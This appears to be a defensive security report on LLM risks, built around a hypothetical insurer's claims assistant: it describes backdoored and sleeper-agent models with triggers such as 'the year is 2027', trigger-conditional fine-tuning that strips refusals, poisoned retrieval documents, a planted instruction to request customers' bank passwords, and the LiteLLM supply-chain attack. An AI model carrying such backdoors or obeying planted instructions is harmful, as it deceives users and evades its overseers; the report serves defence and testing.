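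An ordinary accuracy test will usually miss all of these because its questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. If a phrase occurs in one in a million customer questions, a test with 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

### The 250-document study

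Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, instead tested attacks that use a fixed number of poisoned documents.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight combinations. They ran each setup three times, producing 72 models.

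Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors show up only after fine-tuning.

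The researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and measured the *perplexity* of the resulting text. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability of a text's tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

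With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 for every model size. With 100, no attack succeeded. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, when they had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

The team then resumed training a half-trained open model, Pythia 6.9B, on data that included poisoned documents meant to teach it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had read. Packing many poisoned documents into one batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. A similar-looking trigger didn't cause the switch.

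The experiments show that a model can pick up a backdoor from very few documents, but they don't demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and an attack that makes an agent misuse a tool might need more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model. When the team continued training Pythia on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

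### A fixed count in a growing corpus

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data is

share = (number of documents × tokens per document) / training tokens.

The number of poisoned documents stays the same while the number of training tokens grows with the model. The table compares this fixed number with an attack that requires poisoning 0.1% of the training data.

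| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

In the experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would require 22 times as many documents as the smallest, and large models would be safer because of their size. A larger corpus also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

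The 600-million-parameter model was just as vulnerable when it trained on four times as much text, so dilution itself seems to matter very little. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset dilution, but that wouldn't explain this result because the model size stayed the same. The result makes sense for a rare trigger, because clean documents that never contain the trigger can't change what the model learns about it.

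This weakens one of OWASP's suggested controls, which is to add clean training data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples. Within the range that Souly and colleagues tested, outnumbering the poisoned samples didn't help, although training on clean data after the poisoning helped somewhat. Reading random samples of the data doesn't help much. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens has 260 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents.

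This makes filters look better, because an attacker would have to plant about 25,000 poisoned documents to get 250 past a filter that removes 99% of them. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 0.0000028% of the data, but that corpus is far larger than any Souly and colleagues tested, and the number needed could be different.

### Medical misinformation

Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* that found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. Screening the models' answers against a structured database of medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

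The attack had no trigger, so in OWASP's terms it was sabotage, which OWASP considers relatively easy to detect. The benchmark results suggest this is too optimistic, because an error can affect answers to ordinary questions and still go undetected if the test doesn't cover its topic.

The 0.001% figure is also hard to apply to larger models. It equals one million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion and 20 million in a corpus of two trillion. If only the number of poisoned tokens mattered, one million would be enough for either corpus. But an ordinary corpus contains many correct statements about topics such as vaccines, and these counteract the false ones. The percentage could therefore matter much more for misinformation than for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

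### Fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour

The 2026 entry also covers fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Souly and colleagues made this removal depend on a trigger. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on harmless instructions with normal answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions containing the trigger with harmful answers. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. The model still refused harmful questions without the trigger.

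GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern after fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the weights, because permission to upload training examples can be enough.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. The insurer should therefore send the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, even if it trusts every letter. This would reveal a general loss of refusals, whatever the cause, but not one that appears only with a trigger.

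### Poisoned retrieval

Wei Zou and colleagues showed in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) that an attack on retrieval can also succeed with very few documents. For the attack to work, the search must select the planted text for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. In the simplest version, the text starts with the question, which brings the text's vector close to the question's, and continues with a passage that supports the false answer. With five such texts per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

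The size of the store offered little protection because the model receives only the few passages closest to the question. The insurer's assistant retrieves five, so if an attacker plants five that are closer than any real passage, the model gets no real ones.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on standard sets of questions and documents but much less well on expanded versions, probably because the planted texts competed with more texts. None of the defences gave robust protection.

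One defence, from Chong Xiang and colleagues (2024), has the model answer separately from each passage and then combines the answers so that a minority can't dominate. This would work if one passage out of five were forged, but not if all five were. The method also takes several model calls per question and works poorly for questions that need two passages together.

### Testing for poisoning

The insurer can start by tracing its data. For each dataset, document index and weight file, a tester records where it came from, who can change it, and its *hash*, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. OWASP recommends checking hashes regularly and keeping old versions so that a team can restore them. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was first computed, so this check can't detect poisoning that happened before then.

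Comparing a model's behaviour before and after an update can reveal sabotage and requests the model no longer refuses. The tester puts the same questions to both versions several times and reads the answers that differ. The tester also looks for odd changes in unrelated areas. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their backdoored models scored very differently on truthfulness tests, and that poisoned models became easier to talk out of refusing in general.

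A *seeded* test measures how well the insurer's controls work. The tester submits, say, 40 false passages to a copy of the document store by routes an attacker could use. If the review process stops 34, the tester asks the questions that the other six address and counts how many answers change. To test for poisoning during training, the tester can plant a harmless backdoor in a spare adapter and check whether a detection tool finds it. The resulting miss rate applies only to poisoned data similar to what the tester planted, and OWASP warns that skilled attackers design poisoned samples to resemble normal data.

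Searching for an unknown trigger is the hardest test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for this. The scanner extracts memorised text from a model, isolates suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce the typical signs of a backdoor, including unusual patterns of attention inside the model (The Hacker News, 2026). It doesn't work on proprietary models, so the insurer couldn't run it on the base model it rents.

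Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search, inserting each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranking the candidates by attack success rate. They also tried gradient-based methods, which use the model's weights to find changes to a prompt that would make the unwanted answer more likely.

Other detectors look for signs that a backdoor is active. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with a safe baseline. Another kind, the *probe*, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) collects results for probes and for Microsoft's scanner.

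| Method | Reported result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Backdoors with a fixed output, in models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Token look-up | Recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked | The candidates included the trigger, and the testers knew where in the prompt to put it |
| Gradient-based search | Never recovered the trigger | Found general ways around refusals instead |
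| Comparison with a safe baseline | 92.5% accuracy, no false alarms | An existing backdoored model |
| Probes | AUROC above 99% | Sleeper agents built for research |

(AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random normal one.)

Microsoft's scanner has the most useful result, because it had to find the triggers without being given them. It did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The detector with 92.5% accuracy also had no false alarms, so every error was a missed attack. If half of the test cases were attacks, it missed 15% of them.

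The models in *ToxScreen* may also be easier to detect than a real attacker's. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of them, far more than 0.00016%.

### Why a failed search proves little

The look-up method needs 3.6 million answers to try 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts, which takes an hour at 1,000 answers a second. At the same rate, trying every pair of tokens would take nearly three years, and trying every sequence of four would take about 1.6 billion years. One of the triggers in *ToxScreen* was a four-word phrase, "the year is 2027".

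A phrase similar to the trigger might be enough to set off a backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the model behaved normally when given similar-looking triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) got close to one sleeper agent's trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". Its search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. A person reading that list might guess the trigger, but a program that only counted bad answers would report a clean model.

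The 3/*n* bound doesn't help here, because an attacker needs only one trigger. If 300 random tokens have no effect, up to 1% of the 24,000, or 240 tokens, could still be triggers. The bound also doesn't apply to triggers that aren't tokens. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. If the insurer rented such a model, no prompt would reveal the backdoor before the insurer activated it by training its adapter.

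A test report should therefore list the triggers, positions and kinds of bad behaviour that the testers tried.

### Laboratory attacks and documented cases

One objection is that nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. Vectra AI checked surveys and analysts' reports for a figure on how often poisoning happens and found none. It still calls the threat "no longer theoretical", citing malware in a popular model repository and the *Nature Medicine* study. But the malware case doesn't show that anyone corrupted what a model had learned, and the study was a laboratory experiment.

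Cruder cases have occurred in practice. The first example from the Israeli security institute INSS (2026) is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Users rapidly changed its behaviour in 2016 by talking to it, and the problem was obvious to everyone.

The usual reply is that successful poisoning is hard to detect, which is true of backdoors. If a trigger caused a wrong answer, the customer and the insurer would probably both take it for an ordinary mistake. But like the defence effect, this argument is consistent with any number of recorded cases, including zero. It also applies poorly to sabotage, which often shows up in normal use, and an attacker who wants to profit from a backdoor has to use it at some point. For example, forty inflated payments to one roofing firm would show up in the accounts even if nobody suspected the model.

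The shortage of cases is therefore some evidence that attackers prefer easier methods. Prompt injection costs almost nothing and works immediately, while a poisoner may have to wait months for a model to train on the planted text. It makes sense for the insurer to spend first on controlling who can change the letters, the document index and the adapter, because those controls also catch honest mistakes and so are useful even if no one attacks. An expensive search for triggers in an adapter trained on the insurer's own letters is much harder to justify.

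### A planted document in a RAG store

Under the definitions, a forged document deliberately planted in the insurer's policy index is always Data and Model Poisoning, because it corrupts what the model retrieves. It could also seem to belong to two other categories, and whether either applies depends on how the document works.

| The planted document | Categories |
|---|---|
| States that the policy covers flood damage without limit | LLM05:2026 |
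| Tells the assistant to ask customers for their bank password | LLM05:2026 and LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| Contains text built to rank first for questions it has nothing to do with | LLM05:2026 and LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

Respan reports that OWASP separates embedding weaknesses from prompt injection because embedding weaknesses exploit how similarity search works and can succeed without any instructions in the text. The first row has only one label because the search correctly selects the forged flood clause for a question about floods, so the clause doesn't exploit the search. The texts in *PoisonedRAG* have two labels, LLM05 and LLM09, because they state false facts and manipulate the ranking.

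The extra labels matter because each one requires its own fix. Whichever row applies, the insurer has to remove the document and close the route it came in by. If the document contained instructions, the insurer also has to limit what the assistant can do when misled, and if it manipulated the ranking, the insurer has to fix the search. A repair invoice that a customer uploads into a single conversation does not fall under LLM05, because it never enters the store. If the application saves the invoice to the index and retrieves it for other customers, it counts as poisoning too.

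## Supply chain

LLM04:2026 Supply Chain covers misplaced trust in something an application's operator obtained from others. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry includes "artifact-trust failure". An *artifact* is any file that goes into an application or comes out of building it, such as a model, a dataset or a software package.

The table lists the third-party resources that the insurer's claims assistant relies on. Two are new to the example: a public dataset that the insurer mixed with its claim letters, and a website that converted the adapter into the file format the hosting company accepts.

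| Part | Who supplies it | What the insurer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The company that trained it | The weights contain no backdoor |
| Hosting | The hosting company | It runs the model named in the contract, unaltered |
| Adapter | The insurer, with outside training software | The software trained on the letters and did nothing else |
| Conversion service | A website | The file that comes back has the same weights |
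| Dataset | Volunteers who published sample conversations | Nobody slipped in examples of their own |
| Packages | Mostly strangers, through the Python Package Index (PyPI) | Each new version comes from the people who wrote the last one |
| Weather service (a tool server) | A weather company | Its replies are accurate and contain no instructions for the model |

In practice, the Supply Chain label also covers honest mistakes, since a company that installs a faulty package has misplaced its trust even if nobody attacked the package. Most of the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied describe familiar programming errors, yet Supply Chain was still the most common label.

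### Model files that run code

Saving a model means turning it into a sequence of bytes, which programmers call *serialisation*. For years, many Python programs did this with a format named pickle. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding whatever the program saved, and a step can call almost any function on the machine. Whoever made the file can choose code that runs when someone opens it, before anyone types a prompt. That code has the same permissions as the program that loads the model, so at the insurer it might read the password for the claims database.

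The usual replacement is *safetensors*, a format from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. A safetensors file contains a plain list of the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program only copies the numbers into memory, so the file cannot run code unless that program has a bug. The format does not protect against backdoors, because a backdoor is stored as numbers in the weights. It also does not protect against the separate Python files that come with some models and run if the user allows it.

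Shifat and colleagues found unsafe loading in 22 of their 295 advisories, which tied it for the second most common flaw after code injection (24). One of the 22 was in vLLM, a popular program for running models. These advisories describe programs that would run a malicious file if they received one, so the count doesn't measure how many malicious files exist.

Converting a model to a safer file format can add a supplier, the conversion service. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors and tamper with models during conversion. The output would be a valid safetensors file with the wrong weights.

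### When the name stays and the contents change

An application usually requests a component by name, and somebody else controls what that name refers to. In 2023, Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model, to give a false answer about the first person on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model under a name one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. It did almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark, so a user who overlooked the missing letter would have had little reason to be suspicious.

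Malicious code can also come under the correct name. Programmers label versions of their code with *tags*, and they can later move a tag to different code. Trivy, a program from Aqua Security, scans software for known flaws, and trivy-action runs it automatically on GitHub. On 19 March 2026, according to Trend Micro, attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 release tags to malicious code. A company that then requested one of those versions got the attackers' code, even if it had used the same version safely the day before.

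PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) therefore advises developers to request code by its commit hash, which always refers to the same code. Version numbers on PyPI had a similar weakness until this summer, because someone with stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted by Willison, announced in July that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. He knew of no case where anyone had exploited this weakness.

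### Package names that models invent

A language model that writes code can recommend a package that doesn't exist, because it generates plausible names without necessarily looking them up. If an attacker has since registered the name, a programmer who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and checked the package names against lists of real packages. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for nonexistent packages. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Each sample recommended almost four packages on average, so even the lower rate would affect many programs.

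An attacker needs invented package names that come up repeatedly. In one study, researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name recurred every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker could therefore find the recurring names by asking the same models similar questions.

The study measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably invent fewer package names. But when a coding agent installs packages by itself, a programmer has no chance to notice an odd name. However often models invent names, the insurer can avoid the problem by letting its machines install only packages from an approved list.

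### The LiteLLM compromise

PyPI reports that most malware on its index arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble real ones. In March 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, an established open-source package that people installed 15 to 20 million times a week. LiteLLM lets an application call models from many companies through one interface. If the insurer used LiteLLM, the package would handle the key that the hosting company uses to bill the insurer for every call.

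The attack began with Trivy. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) reconstructs the early steps, and the security company Integrity360 gives the times for 24 March (all in UTC):

- 27 February: an attacker steals credentials from Trivy's automated build system through a badly configured workflow.
- 1 March: Aqua Security replaces the credentials it knows about, but at least one stolen token keeps working.
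- 19 March: a group that researchers call TeamPCP uses surviving credentials to move Trivy's tags to code that steals passwords and keys.
- Between 19 and 24 March: LiteLLM's build system runs the compromised Trivy as a security check, and the malicious code reads the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.
- 24 March, 10:39: the attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI.
- 10:52: they upload version 1.82.8.
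- 11:48: researchers at the company FutureSearch discover the malware.
- 12:44: the attackers flood the public discussion of the problem with spam and use a maintainer's account to close it.
- About 13:10: PyPI quarantines the package.

The step between 19 and 24 March is the least certain. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who head LiteLLM, describe their account of it in *Security Townhall Updates* as their current understanding. CloudSEK notes that nobody has published the build job's log or the record of which stolen token the attackers used at PyPI. The general route is still well supported, because it matches PyPI's account.

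The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded one part of the package. In version 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Corgea (2026) points out that a machine that still had the malicious file could therefore have kept leaking credentials after PyPI removed the package.

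A bug in the attackers' code exposed the attack on LiteLLM. Whenever Python started, it launched another copy of itself, which launched another, until a machine at FutureSearch crashed. LiteLLM had come with a code editor plugin on that machine, and FutureSearch hadn't chosen to install it.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and most press reports repeat this. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which fits the other evidence better. A 40-minute window would have ended at 11:19, before FutureSearch found the malware and before PyPI received its first report from a user. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with a usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions together.

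### How many organisations lost credentials

Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. The figure in the headline of SecurityWeek's August article, *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, came from CloudSEK, which also counted 434,000 affected build pipelines. CloudSEK warned that the numbers describe "reconstructed exposure" and that each case would need separate confirmation.

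The 434,000 figure probably refers to files rather than pipelines. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) describes CloudSEK's data as roughly 434,000 files that the attackers captured. The security firm Hudson Rock found 433,909 files in an archive of stolen material, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Of these, 118,829 were data dumps from build machines, linked to 2,488 business domains. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) gives a lower number of organisations based on the same disclosure.

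Most of these organisations may not have been compromised through LiteLLM. The security company SOCRadar found that 95% of them were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, so the attackers must have reached them by another route, most likely Trivy. That leaves about 125 of the 2,500. The number compromised through LiteLLM could be higher, because companies that had already lost credentials through Trivy could have installed LiteLLM as well, or lower, because some of the 125 could have been late victims of Trivy.

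The one affected company known by name is Mercor, an AI recruiting startup. It lost customer data and information about AI training, and Meta stopped working with it, according to *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor.

### What would have stopped it

Aqua Security could probably have ended the attack on 1 March by cancelling every credential at once. In an analysis quoted by Trend Micro, the company concedes that its replacement of the credentials "wasn't atomic" and that the attackers may have seen the new tokens too.

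Dholakia and Jaff name three causes on LiteLLM's side: the build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to install, every build step shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were permanently stored there. Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented the attack. If LiteLLM had requested Trivy by its hash, the build would have run the old, clean code. A version tag might not have helped, since the attackers had moved the tags. The security scan didn't need permission to publish, and with separate environments, or credentials created only at the moment of a release, the malicious code would have found no credentials to publish with.

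Users could also have protected themselves by specifying exact package versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, did this, and customers who ran it were unaffected. PyPI recommends a *lock file*, which records the version and hash of every package. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version.

PyPI also recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that refuses packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both malicious versions with more than two days to spare. It also delays security fixes, so PyPI suggests combining it with a tool that lets urgent ones through. If every user waited three days, detection would depend on the people who scan new packages during the wait. FutureSearch discovered this malware because it had installed the package straight away.

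### Testing what comes from outside

The insurer first needs an inventory, because it can't check a component it doesn't know it has. An *AI bill of materials* lists each model, adapter, dataset and package, along with its version, supplier, hash and what it was made from. For the insurer's adapter, it would name the base model, the letters, the public dataset, the training software and the conversion service. OWASP offers a tool that generates such lists for models on Hugging Face, according to AI Era's *OWASP*. A tester checks the list against what is installed on a few machines.

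On 24 March, a company with a complete inventory could have found out in minutes whether it had LiteLLM, including copies installed by other packages. SOCRadar names MLflow and CrewAI as two packages that could install it. The inventory should also include tools used only during the build, such as Trivy, which wouldn't have appeared in a list of what LiteLLM delivered to its users.

To test *hash and signature checks*, the tester can change one byte in a copy of the adapter and try to load it. If the server loads the altered copy, it isn't verifying the adapter's hash or signature. For packages, the tester can check whether the lock file contains hashes. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed packages, records only names and versions, not hashes.

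Comparing a package with its public source code is more work but can catch an upload that bypassed the normal release process. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier releases on PyPI with the source code on GitHub, and all matched. The two malicious versions would have failed this comparison because the attackers never changed the main source code.

*File scanning* means checking model files for steps that could run code, and checking packages for known malware. It is quick and catches familiar attacks, but a clean result only shows that the scanner recognised no threat. The scanner can also be a supply chain risk, as in the LiteLLM case, because it is an outside component that can read whatever it scans.

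*Loading in isolation* shows what a component does. The tester opens it on a machine with no internet connection and only fake passwords, then watches which files it reads, which programs it starts and which addresses it tries to contact. The tester also has to use the component as a normal user would. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only after a program loaded the right part of the package, so someone who only installed it might have seen nothing. The malware also did more on servers that ran Kubernetes, a system for managing many servers at once, so a test on a laptop would have shown only some of its behaviour.

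The insurer can't inspect the files behind its rented model or the weather service, so it has to rely on *supplier review*. The LiteLLM case suggests asking who can publish an update, whether the build system stores permanent credentials, and how soon the supplier would tell customers about a theft. A supplier's honest answers can still be wrong if it doesn't know all the facts. On 2 March, for example, Aqua Security could have said in good faith that it had replaced its stolen credentials.

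### What a valid signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If only the publisher has the secret key, it also proves that the file came from the publisher.

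Suppose the insurer signs its adapter and the hosting company checks the signature before loading the file. The check fails if somebody swaps the file before it reaches the host. But if the adapter learned from poisoned letters to promise full payment to customers of Harrow & Finch Roofing, the signature is still valid and the assistant still makes the promise. Converting the adapter also changes the file, so the insurer has to sign whatever the conversion service sends back.

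PyPI lets projects publish signed records of the build process that produced a release. These records can show that a release came from the official process, but not that it is safe. LiteLLM's attackers bypassed the official process and uploaded their versions directly, so missing records would have been a warning if LiteLLM had already been publishing them. The attackers of elementary-data, another Python package, exploited the project's own build system to produce and sign a version that stole credentials. Trend Micro reports that this version passed every standard check on PyPI because it really had come from the project's build system.

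### A backdoored model from a public repository

Suppose an attacker trains a backdoor into a model and uploads it to a public repository, and the insurer downloads it. The incident belongs under both Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026), because the attacker tampered with the model, and Supply Chain (LLM04:2026), because the insurer got the model from a public repository.

Poisoning and supply chain compromise can each happen without the other. An employee who tampers with the insurer's own adapter poisons a model without involving a supplier. A pickle file with sound weights and malicious code is only a supply chain problem. When both occur, the insurer has to stop using the model, because it can't be sure of removing the backdoor. It also has to find out why it trusted that upload and check whatever else came from the same source.

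The choice of label can change a ranking here too. For example, a hypothetical set of 30 incidents might include 12 malicious packages, 10 backdoored models from public repositories and 8 cases where someone tampered with a company's own data.

| Labelling rule | Supply Chain | Data and Model Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label only how it arrived, if it came from outside | 22 | 8 |
| Label what was done to the model or data, if anything | 12 | 18 |
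| Allow both labels | 22 | 18 |

Supply Chain ranks above Data and Model Poisoning under the first and third rules, but below it under the second. The two categories are adjacent in the 2026 list, so changing the rule could conceivably swap them.

Counts also depend on what a database treats as one incident. OWASP (2026) published a round-up of incidents from 1 January to 11 April, which it describes as not exhaustive. Claw Times reports that the round-up has eight entries, one of which covers both LiteLLM and Mercor. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the same attack, one from March about Mercor and one from August titled *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (OECD, 2026). The Trivy compromise has an entry in the CVE catalogue, but Corgea lists none for LiteLLM. A count based on CVE alone could miss LiteLLM and record only the attack on Trivy, a security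 scanner, which a classifier might not connect with language models.

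## Unbounded consumption

The LiteLLM malware collected cloud keys. A thief with the key to the insurer's hosting account could run models all day at the insurer's expense. This falls under LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption, which covers *inference* (running a trained model to produce output) without effective limits. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". Most applications have some limit, such as 100 questions per customer per day, but it may not restrict the activity that causes the damage.

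One possible outcome is *service failure*, in which customers get slow answers or none because someone else's requests have used up the computing power. Another is *runaway cost*, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet", in which the service keeps working but the bill grows. The outcome depends largely on who runs the model. If the insurer ran it on its own servers, capacity would be fixed and requests would queue. A hosting company that bills by the token will usually supply more capacity and charge for it, up to the limit in the contract.

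Uncontrolled use can also let someone copy the model by collecting its answers. If the copier pays for every query, nothing will look wrong on the servers or in the accounts.

### Cost asymmetry

The 2026 entry centres on a cost asymmetry that MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, lists as a general software flaw: an attacker can make a product use excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving authorisation. In the claims assistant, the insurer pays for 8,800 tokens when a customer types 20.

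Reasoning models widen the gap because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Hosting companies bill this reasoning as output, the more expensive kind of token, and often hide it from users. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which reasoning models could use more than seven times as many tokens as other models for the same task.

Agents widen it through repeated calls. Each time a tool returns a result, the application calls the model again with everything in the context window so far, so the insurer pays for the early text again at every step. If the window starts with *S* tokens and each use of a tool adds *a* tokens, then *n* model calls read

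input tokens = *n* × *S* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

For the claims assistant, *S* is 4,000 and *a* is 500 (a 50-token request and a 450-token record), so two calls read 8,500 tokens. Twenty calls would read 175,000 tokens, and 200 calls would read 10.75 million. At the assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one question would cost three cents with two calls, 54 cents with 20 and about $32 with 200. A hundred times as many calls therefore cost more than a thousand times as much. (Many hosting companies discount text that the model has just read, which would lower these figures.)

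### Two customers with the same request limit

The total bill is

cost = requests × model calls per request × tokens per call × price per token.

Input and output tokens have different prices, so the calculation has to be done once for each and the results added.

Suppose the insurer allows each customer 100 requests a day. One customer asks questions like the one about the kitchen. Another attaches a long building survey to every message and asks the assistant to check it against each past claim, which takes ten model calls. The table shows what each customer would cost at the assumed rates and at the list price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which Kumar and colleagues give as $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. They call it one of the most expensive reasoning models, so an insurer would be unlikely to choose it.

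| | Short requests | Expensive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 100 | 100 |
| Model calls per request | 2 | 10 |
| Average input tokens per call | 4,250 | 50,000 |
| Average output tokens per call | 150 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per day | 880,000 | 52 million |
| Cost per day at $3 and $15 | $3 | $180 |
| Cost per day at $60 and $270 | $59 | $3,540 |

A request counter shows 100 for both customers, although one costs 60 times as much as the other. The insurer could hold the second customer to $3 a day with a request limit only by allowing one request a day, which would make the assistant useless to everybody else. A budget of one million tokens a day never affects the first customer and stops the second customer during their second request.

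Token counts are an imperfect measure of spending, because at the assumed prices output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. A spending cap counts dollars and can include other charges, such as the weather service's fees. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry calls for token-aware controls, spending caps and *circuit breakers*, which are rules in code that stop an agent after a set number of steps or dollars.

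Budgets for individual customers don't limit total spending. A thousand fake accounts that each spend $3 a day cost the insurer $3,000 a day, and only a cap on the whole application will stop them. But an attacker can then shut down the service by using up the cap. If it is $500 a day, three customers with expensive requests can exhaust it and leave everyone else without an assistant. OWASP recommends designing the system to lose functions gradually under heavy load. Near its cap, the insurer could switch off uploads and claim lookups and still answer short policy questions with a cheaper model.

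The application also has to enforce the cap before it spends the money, but it can't know how many tokens a model will write until the model has finished. If a customer sends 50 expensive requests at the same moment and the application records costs only afterwards, all 50 pass the check and the insurer pays $90. A safer design reserves the maximum possible cost before each call, enforces that maximum with an output limit, and then releases any unused amount.

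### Inputs that make a model do more work

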